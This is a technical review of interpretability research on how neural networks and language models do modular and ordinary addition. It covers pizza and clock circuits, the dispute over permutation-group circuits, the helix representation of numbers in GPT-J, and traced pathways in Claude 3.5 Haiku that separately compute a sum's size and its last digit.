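With unequal phases, the vote can remove this error too. A neuron with phases of 0° and 90° receives 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37 from 1 + 7 and 0 + 1 = 1 from 3 + 9, even though both pairs have the same midpoint. For neurons that square their input, the factor becomes cos²((w(a − b) + φ − φ′)/2). If the neurons' phase differences are evenly spread, it averages ½ for every pair. A network with a torus can therefore avoid the pizza's weak pairs without placing a and b on a clock and adding their angles in one step.

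He and colleagues also tested how much the network depends on its exact activation function. They trained a network with ReLU and then substituted other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is chance for 23 answers. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and balanced phases cancel the x term. The result supports treating some differences between networks as implementation details, since several functions can do the same job in the same place.

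### First-layer geometry and output scores

The networks of Sager and colleagues score between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance and gain almost nothing from an added pizza term, which seems at first to contradict the claim that networks start with a pizza.

The architecture accounts for much of this. These networks have two hidden layers of 256 neurons and no attention. They receive the two numbers side by side, with separate weights for each, so nothing pushes the two phases of a neuron to be equal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found tori in networks that receive the numbers' vectors side by side, and those networks also scored high on distance irrelevance. Sager and colleagues' result is what we would expect from a torus, although they did not check for one. Their result provides little evidence about transformers with ordinary attention.

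| Network | First-layer representation | Does the right answer's score depend on a − b? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | Disc | Strongly |
| Ordinary attention | Mostly a disc | Varies widely between networks |
| Numbers side by side, one hidden layer | Torus | Little |
| Sager and colleagues, two hidden layers | Not tested for a disc or torus | Little |

First-layer geometry therefore describes what information the neurons receive about a and b, while output scores describe what the whole network computes from it. The original pizza account linked the two, because reading a midpoint with one frequency produces scores that depend on a − b. But a network can start from a disc and still correct its scores later. Yip and colleagues found that doubled frequencies made the full logits of a network with constant attention look more like a clock's.

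Sager and colleagues use another standard of sameness. They distinguish the algorithm, which they take to be the periodic computation, from the circuit, the set of neurons that carries it out. By changing how training divides the learning signal among neurons, they raised the effective number of neurons in the first layer from about 154 to 254 out of 256 without changing the periodic computation. Networks with the smaller circuits then learned subtraction about twice as fast.

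Calling two such networks the same algorithm also leaves much of their output unexplained. When two networks were trained in the same way from different random starting weights, their logits had a correlation of only 0.446, so they shared about a fifth of their variance. Networks trained in different ways had similar correlations, from 0.427 to 0.467, which is reasonable evidence that the training method did not change the kind of computation.

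### The dispute over permutations

A similar disagreement arose over a task in which order matters. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as performing one after the other. With this operation, the permutations form a group called S₅. The integers modulo n also form a group under addition, which makes the two tasks comparable.

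*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve every such task by multiplying matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, these matrices rotate the plane, and multiplying them gives the clock's identities, so the clock is a special case. The network scores a candidate c by multiplying the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c, then adding up the diagonal entries of the result. This total, called the trace, is largest when c is the right answer.

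Their main network fitted the proposal well. The traces from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits of all 120 answers, and removing the remaining variation did not hurt performance. The representations a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied between runs. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished strong universality, in which every network learns the same circuits, from weak universality, in which networks draw different circuits from one family. They found evidence only for the weak form.

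In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron tested membership in a coset, and they found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a trivial case with one-by-one matrices.

A typical neuron helps determine whether a particular object ends up in a particular position, say object 5 in position 1. The first permutation moves object 5 to some middle position, and the second fills position 1 from some middle position. Object 5 ends up in position 1 exactly when these two middle positions are the same. The neuron gives the five possible middle positions values such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one permutation, and the opposite values for the other. When the positions match, the values cancel and the neuron does not fire. When it fires, it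 raises the scores of arrangements in which object 5 is somewhere else. There are 25 such object-position pairs, and together they identify every permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested this with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's values reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected from the cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the error further, because a neuron can then fire for mismatches in both directions.

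Researchers could not settle this dispute from the logits. For the larger of the two representations in the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, the trace equals the number of positions where the candidate agrees with the right answer, minus 1, so a network that multiplied matrices would produce the same scores as one that counted matching positions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each described part of a larger structure. In that four-dimensional representation, each permutation's matrix shuffles five evenly spaced vectors. The network has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. Each neuron's input weights fit both groups' descriptions, and Wu and colleagues prove that any input weights that fit both must have this form.

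Unlike the earlier accounts, theirs also explains why networks learn one representation of S₅ much more often than another that uses matrices of the same size. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether an explanation could be used to prove that a network is accurate without trying all 14,400 pairs. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network from the explanation, checks it with a single input, and calculates how far the real network could differ from it. Of 100 networks trained on S₅, 45 received a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair. A similar program based on the coset account gave every network a guaranteed accuracy of 0%. This does not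 refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may make the guaranteed accuracy too low.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the 100 networks, 45 did not fit their account. In some, pairs of vectors were missing, and in others, a quantity that should have been constant varied from neuron to neuron. Yet all 100 fitted both of the earlier descriptions. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results went in the same direction. A description can therefore be true of every network and pass its causal tests without determining how the neurons work together.

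This weakens one part of the case for unification. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will contain coset circuits, exact or approximate, and they cite the work on permutations in support. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to groups whose elements are lists of remainders modulo a single prime. But finding cosets in the neurons of a network trained on another group would not show that the neurons combine in the same way.

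The support for a shared structure is firmer at the level of single neurons. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that training a two-layer network with squared activations on the whole table of a finite group drives each neuron to a single basic representation, which for modular addition is a single frequency. They derive the majority vote only for groups in which order does not matter, so the proof does not show how the neurons' contributions combine for permutations.

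### What has to match

McCracken and colleagues illustrate the idea of one algorithm with different implementations using breadth-first search, which remains the same algorithm whether a program stores its waiting list as a queue or a linked list. The example can also support treating mechanisms that share a template as different algorithms. Breadth-first and depth-first search both keep a list of places to visit, take one, and add its neighbours to the list, but breadth-first search takes the oldest entry and depth-first search takes the newest. Programmers call them different algorithms because they visit places in a different order and only breadth-first search is sure to find the shortest path.

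A common template is therefore not enough to make two procedures the same. We also have to ask whether the template leaves out a difference that matters for the question at hand. Constant and ordinary attention match by some standards and not by others:

| What has to match | Do constant and ordinary attention match? |
|---|---|
| Final answers after successful training | Yes |
| Type of neuron in the first layer | Mostly |
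| Shape of the first-layer representation | Nearly, in most networks |
| Scores for all candidate answers | Often not |
| Effect of changing one number's vector | Often not |

The approximate Chinese remainder theorem covers the first three rows. It excludes a network that has only memorised its training pairs, and McCracken and colleagues used it to predict, correctly, that the number of frequencies would grow slowly. But it allows a network to use one frequency, five or all of them, and it allows discs, tori and products. If we knew only that a network fitted this scheme, we could not predict which sums would fail if a researcher removed all but one circle. The pizza account can be used to predict this, and the prediction was right for the pizza network of Zhong and colleagues.

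The original division into clock networks and pizza networks has not held up well, since most of the supposed clocks begin with a disc. The two formulas still usefully describe a network's scores, where they lead to different predictions about damage and error. McCracken and colleagues are right that these networks belong to one family, in much the sense of the weak universality that Chughtai and colleagues found for permutations. But we can't predict how a network will behave when part of it fails just from its membership in the family.

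## The helix account of addition in language models

Circles suit modular addition because both wrap around. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model that used circles for it would also have to track the size of the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models represent each number on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add two numbers with a version of the clock procedure.

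GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Every prompt began with a short instruction, such as "Output ONLY a number", because the models did significantly better with one.

### The coordinates of a number

An ordinary helix has one circle and one straight direction, like a spring. A generalized helix has several circles with different periods, all sharing one straight direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which gives nine quantities for each number a:

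B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

For the number 68, these are

B(68) = [68, 1, 0, −0.81, −0.59, 0.31, −0.95, −0.43, −0.90]

The third entry is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the quantities carry information. Multiplying the list by a fitted matrix C approximates the model's internal vector for 68. Each column of C is the direction in which one of the nine quantities appears. At a given layer, the same matrix applies to every number.

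To find the periods, the researchers ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the vectors after the first layer. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. Many slower waves also appeared, and the researchers chose a period of 100 partly because they assumed that the model follows the decimal system. The analysis was somewhat fragile, since the wave with period 2 disappeared when they included the number 361. Later tests showed that GPT-J does use the period-2 wave.

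The straight direction is easier to see. GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99 vary most along one direction, and their position along it is almost a linear function of the number. This pattern breaks sharply at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

On a helix, a model could add 68 and 57 by adding their linear coordinates and their angles:

| Coordinate | 68 | 57 | Sum | Numbers that match |
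|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 68 | 57 | 125 | 125 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| Period 5 | 216° | 144° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| Period 10 | 288° | 252° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| Period 100 | 244.8° | 205.2° | 90° | 25, 125, 225, … |

The line alone would be enough for addition if it were perfectly precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors that accounted for 99.7% of the variance, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J got more than 80% right. With the circles, the line only has to separate 125 from numbers such as 25 and 225, so it can be off by dozens.

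### Replacing a real vector with a fitted one

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone does not show this. In a run on 31 + 57, replacing the vector for 31 with the one for 68 should raise the logit of 125. If the helix approximation of the vector for 68 raises that logit by about as much, the approximation contains most of the information required for the addition.

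They compared the helix with three other approximations of similar size. One kept the nine principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Another used the four circles without the line, and the last used a polynomial of degree nine. They also tried five other tasks, each with one varying number. The table gives the average rise in the right answer's logit at the best layer of GPT-J.

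| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial | Real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a modulo 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

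For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the real vector's effect and clearly outperforms the principal components. For subtraction, it achieves 95%. The principal components do better on division, multiplication and the equation, though only slightly on the equation. The polynomial does as well as the helix on division and nearly as well on multiplication, so the circles seem to add little in those tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that GPT-J's number vectors probably have further structure that the helix misses.

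The line contributes surprisingly little to addition, partly because the circle with period 100 already gives the size of any number below 100. The circles alone score 6.83. The comparison with principal components is also less demanding than it looks, because those components capture the most variation whether or not later layers use it. Nine better-chosen directions might do better than the helix.

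Several checks make it unlikely that the helix fits only because it has enough adjustable parameters. It still beat the principal components when fitted to 80% of the numbers and tested on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's directions from the vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. Together, these results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses these coordinates of the input numbers in addition.

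### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the helix through GPT-J's 28 layers and described four stages:

1. Each of the two numbers has a helix at its own position in the prompt.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum.
4. MLPs 19 to 27, with the help of a few heads, turn the sum's helix into scores for the possible answers.

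Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads produced 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the helices of the two input numbers, and five late heads pass the sum's helix to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, carry the helices of both inputs and the sum, and may help compute the sum.

The MLPs have more influence on the result, and eleven of them account for 95% of the effect of all 28. From layers 14 to 18, their outputs match the sum's helix more and more closely, and they affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 onward, the match is worse, but the MLPs have a larger direct effect on the logits. At some layers, an approximation of the last position's vector built from only the sum's nine helix quantities worked better than one built from 27 principal components.

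The researchers also estimated each neuron's effect on the answer, kept the 4,587 neurons with the largest effects (about 1% of the total), and mean-ablated the others. GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. They then described each remaining neuron's input, before its activation function, with a formula made of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, where the waves had the helix's four periods. The formula has 27 adjustable constants to fit each neuron's input on 10,000 sums.

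Substituting the formula's values for the real ones preserved roughly 75% of the neurons' performance. The missing quarter could come from small errors across thousands of neurons or from patterns outside the helix. The formula fitted the more influential neurons better. The neurons followed mainly waves in a and b before layer 19 and waves in a + b after it, as expected from the four stages.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit the last stage. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Suppose the model scores each candidate for 68 + 57 by how well its angles match those of the sum, weighting each circle equally. The right answer, 125, scores 4. Both 115 and 135 match exactly on three circles and are 36° off on the fourth, so they score 3.81, while 124 and 126 score 1.12.

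Errors of −10 were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, so a missed carry, which would also make an answer 10 too low, is a less likely explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the step from the sum's helix to the logits, where GPT-J is also slightly biased towards smaller answers. A bag of heuristics could make the same mistakes if its last-digit rules were reliable but its range rules were not.

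### The missing step between two helices and one

The main gap in the account is in the third stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that MLPs 14 to 18 receive helices for the two numbers and produce one for the sum, but they could not isolate the calculation in between. They suspect it uses the Clock algorithm's trigonometric identities.

If GPT-J represents all numbers on a helix, then any procedure that produced 125 as an intermediate result could write it in that form, so finding the sum's helix does not show which procedure the model used. It could take midpoints, as in the pizza account, or combine many heuristics. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence about how GPT-J represents the numbers and their sum than about how it adds them.

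The evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. The helix worked well for its input numbers, but the sum's helix was a considerably worse approximation of the vector at the last position. Llama's gated MLPs may be one cause of the difference. A neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two quantities computed from the incoming vector, while a neuron in GPT-J computes only one. In a blog post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni writes that language models probably use several algorithms coupled together.

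A gated neuron could easily carry out the multiplication that the clock's identities require, and Feucht and colleagues found some evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B. They examined the two factors that each of the model's 28 addition neurons multiplies. For questions such as what time it will be four hours after 18:00, 17 of the neurons took one factor mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. In one neuron, the first factor was high when the starting hour was a multiple of 5, and the second was high when the number of hours to add left a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

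For plain sums, however, both factors in all 28 neurons depended on both numbers, and the researchers did not reduce the calculation to the clock's identities.

A model can also represent the inputs on circles without clearly producing a circle for the sum. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applied a linear probe to a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic. At the position where the model gives its answer, the probe recovered the last digits of both inputs but almost nothing about the last digit of their sum.

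### Later work on the geometry of numbers

Wave-like number representations are very common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies. A probe built from waves could usually read a number with more than 80% accuracy at almost every layer, even when the number appeared in an ordinary sentence about medicine or cooking. Probes trained only on arithmetic prompts did much worse on such sentences, so results from one prompt format may not hold for others.

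The waves may not have developed for arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) attributes similar patterns to regularities in how often words occur together. For example, word vectors trained on Wikipedia place the months in a circle in the right order, although nothing in that training requires adding months. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds waves in all the language models it examines, but only some of these models arrange numbers so that a linear probe can separate the numbers into groups. Whether a model does this depends on its training data, architecture, tokenizer and training method.

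*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) offers a rival description based on size. It reports that models space numbers roughly logarithmically, so that 10 and 20 are farther apart than 80 and 90. A logarithmic curve looks almost straight over a short range, which would explain why other researchers found a line. The paper is weak evidence against the circles because the study was designed to test for periodic patterns only if curves for size explained less than 20% of the variance. They always explained more than 68%, so the test was never run, and the remaining variance could contain circles.

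In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark. They compared how well several shapes fit the vectors at the equals sign, in both addition and multiplication. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was either a torus or a ribbon, which here means a helix whose radius changes with the number. The plain helix they tested had only one circle, so the result is not evidence against the generalized helix, which has four.

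The researchers also tested whether a shape belongs to the quantity a probe is looking for or to a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle for the last digit might just reflect a representation of 21. When the researchers removed the directions for such related quantities, the evidence for the shape weakened in 81% of 1,330 tests, including every test of an answer's digits or a carry. This is partly because the related quantities determine the digit arithmetically. Still, finding a circle for the last digit with a probe does not show that the model has worked out that digit separately.

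Removing the directions of the best shape lowered accuracy on addition by an average of 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia-6.9B and 2.0 in Llama 3.1 8B. These averages include early layers, where the removal had almost no effect, so they understate the importance of the shapes in the middle of the network. Still, Llama had the smallest drop, which is consistent with the weaker evidence that it represents the sum as a helix.

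The geometry looks different in models that write one digit at a time. In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found ten clusters in the final layer, one for each digit the model might write. Each cluster had separate strands for carries of 0, 1 and 2. A helix for whole two-digit numbers would not alone explain this arrangement.

### Neuron rules as slices of a helix

Nikankin and colleagues found no single algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B or the Llama 3 models. Their results may differ from Kantamneni and Tegmark's partly because the two groups used different addition problems. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 with no instruction in the prompt, and GPT-J got only 23% of the additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J under much easier conditions, on numbers up to 99, which it seems to represent differently from larger ones.

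Many of the neuron rules could nevertheless be slices of a helix. Suppose a neuron receives some of the sum's helix coordinates and fires when their total exceeds a threshold. The cosine with period 2 is 1 for even sums and −1 for odd ones, so a neuron that receives only this coordinate follows a parity rule. To detect sums that end in 8, a neuron can add three waves that all peak at 8:

| Last digit of the sum | 8 | 7 or 9 | 6 or 0 | 5 or 1 | 4 or 2 | 3 |
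|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Period 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −2.12 | 0.50 | −1 |

With a threshold of 1, this neuron fires only for sums that end in 8. Nikankin and colleagues' program would label it a last-digit rule.

A range rule works similarly. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 165 is above 0.55 for sums from 150 to 180, but also for sums from 50 to 80. The linear coordinate can remove the lower range. If the neuron also receives the sum divided by 100, and the threshold rises to 2, it fires only for sums from 149 to 188. The edges shift slightly, as we might expect of a rule that only approximately matches its label.

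Some of this structure appears in GPT-J, where neurons in late layers that respond to the sum with a certain period often raise the scores of answers spaced by the same period. On this reading, the rules get their information from the helix, which also explains why rules about parity and last digits are common, and the neurons convert the helix's coordinates into scores. Both accounts could therefore be right about many of the same neurons when the model adds small numbers.

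The reconciliation does not extend easily to multiplication and division. Adding angles gives the position of a sum, but no equally simple operation gives the position of a product. The tests of other operations on the helix also used a fixed second number, such as 23 in subtraction, so they did not show how a model combines two varying numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that match remainders on division by numbers such as 3, 7 and 13, including a neuron for multiples of 13 in Llama 3 8B. The helix's periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 cannot provide these remainders.

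Irregular neurons are another difficulty. About 9% of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B matched no rule, and some division neurons promote a few unrelated answers. Even for addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark note patterns in some of Nikankin and colleagues' Llama neurons that they did not see in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as only part of a more complex mechanism.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

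If the helix account is right, the late neurons should depend mainly on the helix of the sum, whereas if they are independent heuristics, many of them should detect their patterns directly from the two input numbers. A grid of activations cannot distinguish the two accounts, because a neuron for sums ending in 8 produces the same diagonal stripes under both.

To test whether GPT-J's late neurons depend on the sum's helix, a researcher could run the model on 68 + 57 and, after layer 18, change only the sum's helix coordinates from those of 125 to those of 148, leaving the rest of the vector, including the helices of 68 and 57, unchanged. If the neurons depend on the sum's helix, those for even sums, for sums ending in 8 and for sums around 150 should all become active, and the model should answer 148. Neurons that work directly from 68 and 57 should continue to favour 125. Kantamneni and Tegmark's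 patching does not settle this, because they replaced the whole vector and so removed any other information that the neurons might normally use.

Feucht and colleagues did something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the circular coordinates after layer 18 with those of another number, and on average the answer moved to that number. But they had to make the coordinates ten times larger than normal, and the change mostly failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". They infer that these coordinates alone do not fully override the later computation. Some later neurons may therefore use other information, but they measured only the final answers and did not check which neurons had changed.

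To cover the unexplained cases, the experiment would have to record the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified, using numbers up to 300 and all four operations. The neuron for multiples of 13 would be especially useful to record, because changing the coordinates with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 should not be enough to control it.

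## Parallel pathways for the size and the last digit of a sum

On a helix, some coordinates give the size of a sum and others give its last digit. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a similar split using a different method, when they traced how their commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) analyses the example further.

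### Tracing 36 + 59

A single neuron in a large model may respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers studied the features of a second network instead. They trained this network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of the model's MLPs. It has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at an average token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLPs produces a replacement model. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to every later one and kept the strongest connections.

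To see what a feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Examples from ordinary text had led them to mistake one feature for a detector of sums that end in 5, but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

Two of the pathways they found for 36 + 59 were:

| Pathway | First step | Lookup step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
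| Size | One number is near 57 | About 36 plus about 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One number ends in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The feature labels are approximate, so the feature for numbers near 57 is also active for 59. Another pathway estimates the size of the sum with intermediate precision. All the pathways feed into features for sums that end in 95, and the model outputs 95.

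The lookup step is necessary because a feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second and fires if the total is above zero. Suppose a feature fired for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which end in 5. The same four contributions make up the totals for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, so at least one of those totals must be positive, and the feature would also fire for a sum that ends in 4 or 6. The model therefore needs features for particular pairs of digits, in effect a memorised addition table for one-digit numbers, before it can have a feature for all sums that end in 5.

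Gated neurons like those in Llama 3.1 8B do not have this limit, because they multiply two totals. For example, (sum − 14.5) × (15.5 − sum) is positive only when the sum is 15. Other models with such neurons may therefore not need lookup features.

The researchers found these pathways in the replacement model, so they tested them in Claude 3.5 Haiku by reversing the sign of the activations in a group of features. Reversing the features for a final 6 suppressed the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95, but left those for sums near 92 mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. Reversing the features for the approximate size of either number instead suppressed the features for sums near 92 and did not affect the last-digit pathway.

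The answer 98 is consistent with the model using 9 + 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should make the model use 6 + 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits. The evidence is stronger for the independence of the two pathways than for any account of what happens when one fails.

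The structure also appears in other sums. Ameisen and colleagues examined the fixed connections between features active on two-digit sums, both in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a small 18-layer model. Features for numbers ending in 5 received input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers. The researchers see this as consistent with the bag of heuristics, and also as a version of the helix account with one precise and one imprecise part. However, some important features, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit any period.

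### What the replacement model leaves out

The transcoder only approximates the MLPs, with an average normalised error of about 22% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, the researchers add a correction that makes the outputs match, but they cannot interpret it. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the graph doesn't explain why attention heads move particular information to the equals sign. Even with a perfect match on one prompt, the replacement could reach the answer by a different mechanism from the original model's. Its predictions of the effects of interventions were reasonably good one layer later but much worse over many layers.

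Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Addition is one of the successes they chose to present, and they drew its pathways by grouping features by hand.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives some evidence that transcoders find real components. The paper examined three open transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Feucht and colleagues had traced addition to 28 neurons. Most of the transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream as those neurons each matched a single one of them. Removing the contributions of these features reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other, weaker features had no strong effect, and the paper attributes them to the way transcoders are trained.

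### The lookup feature outside arithmetic problems

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no plus sign. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements where one period began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a table of business costs where a column rose by a regular amount.

The most surprising case is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore affects the prediction, although mostly through later features. The researchers do not know how the model determines that a citation calls for addition, or which numbers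 to add.

A lookup can also produce an intermediate result. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also feed features that help produce 27. A memorised list of complete problems would not explain this reuse. Similarly, the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are also used for questions about months.

### Why an estimate and a last digit are enough

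Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one number with each last digit. If the size pathway narrows the sum of 36 and 59 to the numbers from 88 to 97, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

Unlike the schoolbook method, the two pathways don't need to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 into the tens column to add 36 and 59. The last digit, 5, leaves 85 and 95 as candidates. The estimate of the sum's size already includes the effect of the carry, so it is closer to 95 than to 85.

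If the model picks the number with the right last digit that is nearest to its estimate, it will be correct whenever the estimate is off by less than 5:

| Estimate of 36 + 59 | Distance to 85 | Distance to 95 | Distance to 105 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 95 |
| 89 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 85 |
| 101 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 105 |

An estimate of 89 is only 6 too low, but it makes the answer 10 too low.

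Rounding both numbers to the nearest multiple of 5 always gives a good enough estimate, because it changes each number by at most 2 and the sum by at most 4. Rounding to the nearest 10 can fail. For 34 + 54, it gives 30 + 50 = 80, and the nearest number that ends in 8 is 78, not 88. So the size pathway can be approximate, but its error must stay below 5. It also doesn't have to separate 179 from 180 exactly, as fixed range rules do, because its window moves with the estimate.

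This scheme predicts that most wrong answers will have the right last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that the errors were multiples of 10 for 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers, 73% of Phi-2's, 87% of PaLM-2's, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that many of GPT-J's answers were 10 too high. A poor estimate of the sum's size explains this, whereas a forgotten carry would make the answer too low.

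### Removing size or last-digit information

Zhou and colleagues tested the division of labour directly in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, in sentences such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it answered 99.7% of unseen problems correctly. When they applied the logit lens to layers 20 to 30, the top answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

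They then looked at what each layer contributed to the scores. Some layers favoured all numbers close to the answer, 108. Others favoured all numbers that shared a property with it, and the MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers. The researchers split these contributions into slow waves, with periods above about 10, and fast waves, with periods of 10 or less. Removing each kind from each type of component had very different effects on accuracy:

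| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without fast waves in attention, the answers were off by less than 6. Both error patterns follow from the window argument when one kind of information is missing.

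Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the sum and attention mainly supplies facts such as whether it is even. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Accuracy is 78.4% when fast waves are removed from attention alone and 27.1% when they are removed from the MLPs as well, so the MLPs must duplicate some of attention's work on the last digit. Attention may also pass on a last digit that MLPs computed at an earlier position in the prompt.

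Attention seems to do much less of the calculation in GPT-NeoX-20B. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied the logit lens after every attention layer and every MLP in this model. The first number in the problem was the top prediction after at least one attention layer in 49% of problems, and the second number in 45%. Neither number was the top prediction after any MLP. They infer, as Stolfo and colleagues did for GPT-J, that attention brings in the numbers and the MLPs combine them. GPT-2 XL without further training was poor at arithmetic and showed no such division. The components that supply the size and the last digit may therefore depend on the model and its training.

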